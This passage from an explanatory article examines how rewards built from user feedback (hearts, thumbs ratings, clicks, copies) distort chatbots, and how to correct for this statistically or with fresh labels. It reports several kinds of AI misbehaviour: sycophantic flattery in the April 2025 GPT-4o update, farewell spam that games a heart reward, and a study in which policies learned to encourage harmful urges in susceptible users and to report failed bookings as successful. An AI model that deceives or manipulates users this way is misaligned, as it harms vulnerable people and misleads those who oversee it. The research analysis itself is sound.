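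| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so a drop of 0.25 points means labellers would choose the most heavily trained policy's answer over the baseline's roughly 44% of the time, a noticeable but moderate loss. Safety violations rose about equally at both weights. The heart model tended to give correct refusals lower scores, and since filtering its training data barely helped, the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

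The most visible failure was the overuse of farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart as they leave, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have a heart. The policy with the largest heart weight sometimes answered unclear messages by repeatedly saying goodbye. Both heart-trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

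A million replies earn about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, and a million from the strongest policy earned about 1,280. Those replies also contained roughly 20,800 more farewells. If farewells still earned hearts at twice the baseline rate, as they did before training, the additional ones would explain only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a change of tone. Han and colleagues found that the replies were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though they were hardly any longer. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but every user got the new tone, including those asking about something else and the great majority who never give hearts.

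### Why an accurate score was unsafe to maximise

The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it seems that the heart model was suitable for training chatbots. The test measured only how well the model predicted hearts, and it compared chatbots that nobody had trained to raise the model's score.

A test on existing chatbots can detect a reward model's errors only if they involve features on which those chatbots differ. Suppose the reward model scores farewells too highly, and all ten earlier chatbots say goodbye in 0.7% of their replies. Every chatbot's average score is then too high by the same amount. Adding a constant to ten numbers doesn't change their correlation with anything, so the test would give the same result however large the error was. A policy trained against the score can raise it by saying goodbye more often, and the error matters only when that happens.

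In Meta's experiment, however, the predictions stayed fairly accurate even after training. With the smaller weight, the average heart score rose by 18% and the actual heart rate by 9.7%. With the larger weight, they rose by 33% and 28%. Oversampling hearts inflated the scores themselves but should roughly preserve these relative changes. Both predictions lie within the A/B test's margin of error, which runs from about 1% to 19% for the smaller weight and from 19% to 37% for the larger.

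The more serious problem was therefore with using hearts as the reward. Users really did give more hearts to a chatbot that labellers would have found less helpful, so even a perfect predictor of hearts would have pushed the policy the same way. Han and colleagues also found that their model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and they considered it useful mainly for tone. They recommend using the score to approve new releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. For training, they suggest rewarding hearts only among replies that already have a high helpfulness score. This should permit a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle of one, though they had not yet tested it.

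### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem that affected far more users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

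OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Meta's controlled experiment shows the same trade-off, as giving more weight to hearts left less room to improve helpfulness.

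The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users liked the new model, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Since the training had rewarded thumbs-up, good results on such measures were to be expected and were weak evidence about flattery. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user data, and later called that decision wrong.

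Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had compared several candidate versions in the A/B test, and that users of the winner were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version went too far to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Afterwards, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

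Even so, the thumbs ratings can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI restored a version from March, before the April update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called that version, among others, too sycophantic. OpenAI was already using another source of user feedback, which Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) investigated for The Wall Street Journal in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. According to passages quoted in notes by ziyunli, GPT-4o had learned from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, asking which of two answers they preferred. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe.

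Such choices are preference labels, so the episode is evidence about the effects of rewarding whatever pleases users at the moment, whether or not they are asked for their opinion. It can't show how much harm the thumbs ratings did by themselves, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also announced tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers and more weight on long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction might not have helped, since the sycophantic version had also done well on daily return visits. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed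 them, because unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it makes frequent use a doubtful sign of benefit.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", believing that the company had dealt with the worst effects. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, and some of them protested. Such feedback is hard to interpret partly because the users' attachment was sincere.

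### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether a policy could learn to behave badly only with the few people who reward it for doing so. Such behaviour would be harder to notice than flattery of everyone.

The researchers tested this on simulated users in four settings. In the first, a user tells a therapy-style chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. In the second, the chatbot tries to book a trip but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. In the third, the user wants advice on whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, the user asks about politics. A language model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and trained it on the best- and worst-rated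 ones. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad. It uses no separate reward model that the chatbot could exploit, so any bad behaviour came from the ratings.

The starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had safety training and nearly always behaved well. When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, training made it harmful within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, reported failed bookings as successful and agreed with extreme political opinions.

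Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. These users liked having their harmful urges encouraged, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage these users' harmful urges and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Further tests with different clues in the descriptions gave similar results.

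Being rare gives susceptible users little protection, as a small calculation shows. Suppose they give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of cautious ones, while other users give a thumbs-up to 10% and 70%, respectively.

| Policy | Overall thumbs-up rate with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Cautions everyone | 69.2% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 70.4% |

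The third policy has the highest rate, so training favours it if the model can tell the two groups apart. On a dashboard, the change from caution to targeting would look like an ordinary gain of 1.2 percentage points.

Standard tests did not reveal the change either. A policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which contain few of the clues that set off the behaviour. The researchers also asked a policy trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

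Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. The researchers added ordinary safety data to the training, up to three quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the benchmark scores. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy unexpectedly switched from inventing confirmations to discouraging users from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this behaviour.

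The main limit of this evidence is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate replies. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist and the model can identify them from their messages, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, and argue that the therapy result requires only a small minority of such users. Running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

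Real feedback is also scarce. If 2% of Meta's users were susceptible and gave hearts at the usual rate, a million random replies would include only about 20 hearts from them. A dataset with 100,000 hearts, like Meta's, would include about 2,000 from them, which might be enough to learn from. Published accounts of GPT-4o describe serious harm to some vulnerable people, but OpenAI did not suggest in either of its explanations that the model had learned to single them out.

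### When the behaviour is close to the goal

Optimising for user behaviour worked better for Meta's advertising business. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite advertisers' texts so that more people would click on them.

Advertisers on Facebook often try several texts for one advertisement while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. The researchers turned these records into about 7 million pairs of texts, marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model. Each text had been shown at least 2,000 times. They then trained the policy with a KL penalty, and added a length penalty because the policy tended to write too much.

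In a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model trained only to imitate good advertisements (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more text variations, which suggests that they liked its output.

Clicks on advertisements avoid several problems that hearts have. Meta knows how many times each text appeared, so the measurement includes views without clicks instead of treating them as missing answers. Comparing texts within one advertisement removes most of the influence of the product and the picture, but some differences between viewers remain because Meta's delivery system also affects who sees each text. Advertisers must also approve each text before it runs, so a person can reject one that is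 misleading or off-topic.

The most obvious difference is that an advertiser wants clicks, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for help isn't trying to give it a heart. Accuracy does not explain why training on clicks had the better result, since the click model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs. The heart model scored 85%, though on an easier kind of test, and even predicting hearts much more accurately would not have made hearts a better measure of helpfulness.

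These cases differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most. Comparisons within a single experiment give cleaner evidence. Pang and colleagues changed only the signal and got either more or less hostility, depending on the signal used. Han and colleagues changed only the signal's weight and found that helpfulness fell further as the weight increased. Both the kind of behaviour and the strength of optimisation matter, and a weight harmless for one signal may be too large for another.

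Clicks are also an imperfect measure of what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these are so rare that the data would have been much noisier. Their A/B test also counted clicks, so it can't show whether the new texts led to more purchases or only attracted curiosity. No one asked Facebook's users whether they were glad they had clicked.

Even with this reward model, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain point in training, although their scores kept rising. To choose a version of the model from before this decline, the team used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the click data, and a small set of human preference labels. The second reward model could be used to detect quirks of the first, but it would also have given high scores to texts that earned clicks for the wrong reasons, so only the human labels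 could be used to identify texts that were bad even though people clicked on them.

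## Can the biases be corrected statistically?

Human labels cost money, so a developer with a large log has good reason to try correcting its biases statistically first. Dividing each copy rate by the answer's action propensity would correct them, but the log doesn't contain the propensities. The available methods differ mainly in how they obtain the propensities.

### Giving rare reactions more weight

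*Inverse propensity weighting* counts each recorded reaction as $1/e$ users, where $e$ is the action propensity. In the copying example, half of the satisfied users copied the code block and a tenth copied the explanation, so each copy of the code block counts as two satisfied users and each copy of the explanation counts as ten. This converts the copy rates of 30% for code and 8% for explanations back into satisfaction rates of 60% and 80%.

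The estimate is right on average for any answer. If a share $s$ of users is satisfied and each satisfied user copies the answer with probability $e$, a share $s \times e$ copies it. Weighting each copy by $1/e$ cancels this propensity and gives back $s$.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied the method to search engines, where position bias is a major problem. They weighted each click by the inverse of the probability that a user looks at that rank. They proved that this gives an unbiased estimate of a ranking's quality if users have some chance of seeing every useful result and that chance depends only on things the developer has recorded. Random misclicks don't change which ranking comes out best, as long as users who look at a result are more likely to click a useful one than a useless one, and these probabilities are the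 same everywhere.

The researchers measured the probabilities with a small experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For a week, the engine swapped its top result with the one at a randomly chosen rank among the first 21. If 45% of users click a link in first place and 15% click the same link in fourth, the model implies that users look at fourth place a third as often as first place. The ratio is enough because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

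Joachims and colleagues then trained a ranking model on 21 days of clicks and tested it on live users by mixing its results with those of another ranker. It won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102 against a model trained on the same clicks without weights. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, it won 87 and lost 48. In simulations, the weighted model kept improving with more clicks, while the unweighted one hardly improved. The method works when the propensities have been measured.

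Large weights make the estimates noisy. With 100 readers per answer, one more reader copying the explanation raises its estimate by ten percentage points, and chance alone would put the code block ahead about a quarter of the time. Rarer reactions make the estimates even noisier. If one satisfied user in a thousand gives a heart, each heart has to count as a thousand satisfied users.

Developers can limit the noise by *clipping*, which means raising every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. Joachims and colleagues found that clipping helped on small datasets, and that overestimating small propensities did less harm than underestimating them. But in the copying example, a threshold of 0.2 would reduce the explanation's estimate to 40% and put the code block ahead again. If the developer has the right propensity for the code block, she gets the order right only when the propensity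 she uses for the explanation is below 13.3%.

### Learning without negative examples

A reward model also needs examples of failure, and an answer that the user didn't copy may or may not be one. Researchers call this problem *learning from positive and unlabelled examples*. A common example is medical records, where a diagnosis means that the patient has the disease, but a patient without a diagnosis may also have it and never have seen a doctor.

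Most methods in this field assume that every positive example has the same chance of getting a label, so the developer needs only one number. Suppose she shows the code block and the explanation equally often and knows that 70% of users are satisfied. Since 19% of users copy, about 27% of satisfied users do. Dividing both copy rates by 0.27 gives satisfied shares of 111% for the code block and 30% for the explanation. The first figure is impossible, and the order is still wrong because dividing both rates by the same number can't change it.

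*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the propensity $e$ vary between examples. It counts each copy as $1/e$ satisfied users and $1 - 1/e$ dissatisfied ones. The second number is negative because it offsets the satisfied users who did nothing and were therefore recorded as dissatisfied.

For the explanation, the eight copies count as 80 satisfied readers and −72 dissatisfied ones. The 92 readers who did not copy count as dissatisfied, so the dissatisfied total is 92 − 72 = 20, and both totals match the true numbers. Bekker and colleagues proved that a training loss with these weights is unbiased if the propensities are correct. If the developer assumed a propensity of 5% instead of 10%, she would count 160 satisfied readers out of 100.

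### How ImplicitRM works

In *ImplicitRM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who also proposed the copying formula, train a reward model without knowing the propensities. Their method estimates satisfaction and propensity together from the log. The team presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

In ImplicitRM, a language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which two small neural networks take as input. One network estimates $s$, the probability that the answer satisfies the user, and later serves as the reward model. The other estimates the propensity $e$. The two estimates together give the probability that a reader belongs to each of four groups. The table uses the true values for the explanation, $s = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, and assumes that satisfaction and readiness to act are independent.

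| Group | Readers out of 100 | Probability if the reader did not copy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and active | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Dissatisfied and active | 2 | $(1-s)e/(1-se)$ | 2% |
| Satisfied and passive | 72 | $s(1-e)/(1-se)$ | 78% |
| Dissatisfied and passive | 18 | $(1-s)(1-e)/(1-se)$ | 20% |

An active reader would copy a satisfying answer. The method assumes that people copy only answers that satisfy them, so a reader who copied is certainly both satisfied and active. Bayes' theorem gives the formulas for the other groups, with $1 - se$ as the probability of no copy.

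Let $w$ be the probability that a particular reader was satisfied, and $v$ the probability that she was active. Both are 1 if she copied. If she didn't, $w$ is the third row of the table and $v$ the second. The two networks minimise the averages of these losses over the log:

$$\text{satisfaction loss} = -\big[w \log s + (1-w)\log(1-s)\big],$$
$$\text{propensity loss} = -\big[v \log e + (1-v)\log(1-e)\big].$$

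Training repeats three steps:

1. The networks estimate $s$ and $e$ for a batch of log entries.
2. The formulas turn these estimates into group probabilities, which stay fixed for the next step.
3. Each network takes a small step that reduces its own loss.

A reader who ignores the copy button therefore counts as partly satisfied instead of as a plain failure. If the current estimates are a 0.8 probability that she is satisfied and a 0.1 probability that a satisfied reader clicks the button, she counts as 78% satisfied. Bekker and colleagues used a similar alternating procedure in 2018, but they let the propensity (the probability that a positive case is labelled) depend on only some of the features that predict satisfaction.

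### The results, and the users behind them

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated reactions, so they knew the true labels. They used three rated datasets: HelpSteer for helpfulness, UltraFeedback for overall quality as judged by GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmfulness. They split each scale at its median into good and bad answers, then hid all the bad labels and some of the good ones. They kept the true labels in the test data.

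The table reports $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every silence as a failure | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best existing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, but existing methods achieved more than four fifths of the improvement. Inverse propensity weighting did badly, according to Wang and colleagues because it treats silence as a failure.

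The method performed worse when the researchers either left out the satisfied and passive group or froze the propensity network. $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 0.68 in one variant and 0.65 in the other, though the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which is which. On HelpSteer it fell to 0.24 and 0.22.

The default underlying language model was itself a reward model, so it had already learned something about good answers before it processed the simulated log. That can't account for the whole gain, because $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF also rose from 0.48 to 0.75 with the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, and the other four general-purpose models improved by similar amounts.

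The reward models also produced safer policies. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the safety data and had another language model judge its replies to harmful requests. With the basic method, which counts silence as failure, 84% of replies were safe on the HarmBench benchmark, 90% on StrongReject and 77% on WildGuardMix. ImplicitRM raised these shares to 93%, 97% and 88%, while the best rival methods reached 91%, 94% and 84%. A smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, showed similar gains over the basic method.

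However, the simulated users lacked the behaviour that makes real logs hard to correct. According to the paper's appendix, their chance of reacting depended only on whether the answer was good, not on its topic or form. Every good answer was equally likely to get a reaction, which is the uniform assumption that fails in the copying example, so a code block could not rank above a better explanation. Wang and colleagues found that freezing the propensity network hurt performance and take this as evidence that propensities vary, but freezing it at a wrong constant value would also hurt performance.

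$R^2$ also penalises errors that hardly matter for training a policy. Suppose half of all answers are good, and a model scores every good answer 0.5 and every bad one 0. It ranks the answers perfectly, but its $R^2$ is only 0.5. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from scaling the scores correctly rather than from ranking the answers better.

The safety results have a different weakness. The researchers derived the simulated users' reactions from safety labels, so these users reacted well to harmless answers. Correcting for propensity would not turn real users' complaints about proper refusals into approval, since those users really are dissatisfied. The benchmarks also counted any refusal as safe, so they can't show whether the policies began to refuse harmless requests.

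### Correcting for mistaken reactions

ImplicitRM assumes that a copy always means satisfaction. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026), which shares several authors with ImplicitRM, also allows for mistaken reactions. Its method builds a model of users' errors into the training loss and then weights each example by the inverse of its propensity.

A simple case shows how an error model can help. Suppose one user in ten presses the wrong rating button, and 74% of the ratings are thumbs-up. If $s$ is the satisfied share of the people who rated, then

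$$0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.74,$$

so $s$ is 80%. But 74% is also what a log would show if nobody made mistakes and 74% were satisfied, so the developer needs to know how often people err. Errors matter most when they are more common for some answers than others.

CausalRM reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. It defines propensity as the probability that a user gives feedback on a particular response. Developers can estimate propensity more easily for ratings than for copies, because they can see in a log whether each user gave a rating. But correcting for propensity isn't enough if satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to rate the same response.

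In the earlier example with 830 good answers out of 1,000, 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied users left feedback, or 2.4% overall. Weighting every reaction by the inverse of 2.4% gives about 340 satisfied users and 660 dissatisfied ones, so the estimated share of satisfied users remains 34% instead of the true 83%.

### Why a log cannot split the product

Wang and colleagues base ImplicitRM's claim to be unbiased on a theorem that the satisfaction loss is right on average if the group probabilities are already correct. This is a strong condition, because those probabilities depend on $s$ and $e$, which training has to find.

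The copy rate of 8% fits 80% of readers being satisfied and 10% of satisfied readers copying ($0.8 \times 0.1$), but it also fits 16% being satisfied and 50% of those copying ($0.16 \times 0.5$). Suppose ImplicitRM's current estimate is the second pair. Out of 100 readers, the 92 who did not copy are then each given an 8.7% chance of being satisfied, which adds up to 8 satisfied readers. The eight who copied bring the total to 16, so the estimate stays at 16%. The same calculation leaves the correct estimate of 80% unchanged, along with any other pair whose product is 0.08.

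For a single answer with its own two estimates, the starting guess decides the result. Each time the estimates are refitted to the group probabilities, the ratio $(1-s)/(1-e)$ stays the same. For the explanation, this leads to the following results:

| Starting guess: satisfied, propensity | Final estimate: satisfied, propensity |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 28%, 28% |
| 90%, 50% | 82%, 10% |
| 50%, 90% | 10%, 82% |

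All three final estimates predict a copy rate of 8%. A developer who started at 50% for both quantities would get satisfaction rates of 28% for the explanation and 55% for the code block, which still ranks the two in the wrong order.

Statisticians knew about this problem before it came up for chatbots. Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that a propensity of 100% for every example can explain the observed labels perfectly. In the copying example, this means assuming that everyone who liked an answer copied it, which is the assumption the correction was supposed to replace.

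ImplicitRM's networks learn from thousands of answers at once rather than estimating each one separately, and the patterns across answers may rule out some wrong combinations. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022), Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues call separating the two quantities "clearly impossible in general", but prove that it is possible if each is a logistic function, the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, of a weighted sum of the example's features.

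Even then, the data can't show which curve is satisfaction and which is propensity, because $0.8 \times 0.1$ equals $0.1 \times 0.8$. Furmańczyk and colleagues settle this by assuming that satisfaction has the larger coefficients. ImplicitRM has the same symmetry because its two networks have the same design and input, and exchanging $s$ and $e$ exchanges their losses. The networks are also more flexible than logistic curves, so the proof does not cover them.

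Bekker and Davis describe another assumption that would help: among answers with the same propensity, some satisfy every reader. The copy rate of those answers then equals the propensity. For example, if the most useful explanations satisfy all their readers and 10% of readers copy them, the propensity for explanations is 10%. The developer would still need a reason to believe that such explanations exist, and a way to find them.

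### Data that would reveal the propensity

Randomising how a product displays answers can identify a propensity that depends on the display, as the search experiment did for rank. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) explain in *Unidentified and Confounded?* why it may not be possible to identify the propensity from a log without such variation. They study models that split the tendency to click into one score for the position and one for the item. If the best link always appears first, adding a point to the position's score and subtracting one from the link's score leaves every prediction unchanged.

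Swapping links between positions lets a model separate the effect of a link's position from the effect of its relevance, and not every link needs to appear in every position. One link shown in first and second place and another shown in second and third are enough to connect all three positions. Similar items shown in different positions can also connect those positions approximately, if the model gives similar items similar scores. Hager and colleagues warn that even then, an imperfect model of user behaviour can produce biased results when its errors are related to where the items appear.

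A chatbot that shows several drafts could use this method by shuffling their order. But shuffling doesn't solve the copying problem, because there the propensity depends on the answer's form, and a developer can't give an explanation the same propensity as a code block.

She could change the display in other ways, such as enlarging the copy button for a random half of users. If this raises the explanation's copy rate from 8% to 12%, the propensity has risen by half, but its starting value is still unknown. It may have gone from 10% to 15% with 80% of readers satisfied, or from 50% to 75% with 16% satisfied.

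A developer can estimate the missing number by requesting a small set of labels. Bekker and Davis suggest labelling a random sample to estimate the overall share of positive examples. For copied answers, the developer would need a separate sample for each kind of answer, because using one overall average would mean making the uniform assumption again.

Suppose she asks 400 randomly chosen readers of explanations whether the answer met their needs, and 80% say yes, with a standard error of two percentage points. Since 8% of readers copy explanations, the propensity is about 10%. If the log then shows that 9% of readers copied a new explanation, she can estimate that it satisfied 90% of them without asking anyone to rate it.

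This works only if the new explanation has the same propensity as the ones in the sample. A short explanation that people like to quote may have a different one, so the developer should test her estimates on a second labelled sample. She also needs nearly everyone she surveys to respond, because a survey answered only by annoyed or enthusiastic readers will have its own selection bias. And if readers say that flattering answers helped them when they did not, the correction will carry that mistake into every estimate based on the log.

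## Does retraining on fresh human labels correct a reward model?

Estimating action propensities requires at least a few human labels, and those labels go out of date when training changes the policy. A developer who can afford more labels can take the simpler approach of asking people to compare the policy's newest answers and refitting the reward model to their judgements.

### What an updating round can correct

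An updating round with people in it has five steps:

1. The developer deploys the current policy to users or to paid labellers.
2. The policy gives two or more answers to each of a new set of prompts, which makes the answers on-policy data.
3. Labellers say which answers they prefer.
4. The developer refits the reward model, usually on the old and new labels together.
5. The developer trains the policy against the new reward model and deploys the result, which starts the next round.

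Retraining on fresh labels is meant to address distribution shift. Suppose the first policy's answers run from 50 to 200 words, and labellers usually prefer the longer ones because they are more complete. The reward model learns to add a point for every extra 100 words. A policy trained on that score may start writing 800-word answers, which earn six more points than 200-word ones. Labellers would find such answers tiresome, but nobody has yet labelled an answer that long. In the next round, labellers compare 800-word answers with 300-word ones and mostly pick the shorter, so the retrained reward model no longer gives a bonus for every extra word.

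Fresh labels can't correct a bias that all the labellers share. Suppose labellers choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time, although users would be better off without the flattery. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a bonus of about half a point. A reward model retrained on new labels from the same people would learn the same bonus. Retraining would stop the policy from flattering users more than labellers like, but the policy would still flatter them more than is good for them.

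Each round of retraining is also limited by which answers the policy produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that if the policy rarely gives the best answer, ordinary sampling may never produce it. If a better style of answer appears once in 100,000 samples, a round of 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 samples, has about a 10% chance of including at least one example.

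### From video games to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. They collected labels throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they also tried using only labels from the beginning, with the game's true score providing the labels instead of a human. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

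Anthropic applied the idea to chatbots in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. At first, the two models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the model used in training scored it higher than the other did, a sign of overoptimisation. The researchers attributed this to having too few labels for very good answers, so they collected more by having crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies.

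To check that the benefit didn't come simply from having more labels, Bai and colleagues used two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from early models. The other was an equal mix of early answers, answers that a reward model had picked from several candidates, and answers from policies trained in previous rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. The training settings were also identical, so the gain must have come from the choice of answers to label.

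The final reward model still agreed with crowdworkers on only 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% of pairs with selected answers and 67% of pairs from the trained policies. Part of this decline probably reflects the difficulty of choosing between two good answers. Similarly, in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot of that name, the helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure.

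Some of Anthropic's errors came from the question it asked crowdworkers. To collect data on harmful behaviour, the researchers had them provoke the chatbot and then pick the *more* harmful of two answers. The labels therefore showed what to avoid but gave very little information about what a good reply to a troubling request looks like. Early policies responded to almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, so Bai and colleagues hoped to ask for the best answer in future.

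By 2023 Meta was routinely updating its reward models with fresh human labels. Its team collected labels in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million comparisons in all, and trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model. The team warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly unless it learns from the latest policy's outputs. However, the third version of the chat model, which learned only from answers sampled from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models.

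### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Company reports rarely show how much overoptimisation the extra rounds remove, because companies change many things between versions. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. This simulated judge had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models trained on the judge's labels had 70 million or 160 million.

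In each round, the policy answered 1,000 prompts twice and the judge chose between the answers. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a small KL penalty. They ran four rounds and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. They repeated nearly every set-up eight times with different random seeds.

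| Design choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Newest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward used in training | Newest reward model; average score of all reward models so far; lowest of their scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference between small models; larger ones gained more from combining |
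| Policy's starting point | Last round's final policy; a blend of last round's start and finish; the original policy | The original policy was most reliable |

With the best combination, the gap between the reward model's score and the judge's score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 units of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. But most methods gained little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

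Some of the remaining error also did not show up in average scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full spread of scores from the judge and the reward model, because a few answers with very inflated scores can strongly affect training. The mismatch shrank at first but grew again in every round when the policy moved far from its starting point. Retraining made it safe to optimise against the reward model for longer, but not indefinitely.

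By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the labels had 4,000 comparisons, while the one trained on only the newest labels had 1,000. Some of the advantage of keeping all the labels therefore came from having more data. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 labels still did much better than the first round's model, which had the same number. This agrees with Anthropic's comparison of equal-sized datasets, where recent labels helped even without adding more data.

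Combining reward models from different rounds was less effective than keeping all the labels. With the small models, averaging the reward models' scores did no better than using the newest one alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to keeping all the labels, but both methods require running every old reward model during training, which takes more memory and computing time. Averaging the models' parameters avoids this extra computation and memory use, but it showed no clear advantage in the tests with small models.

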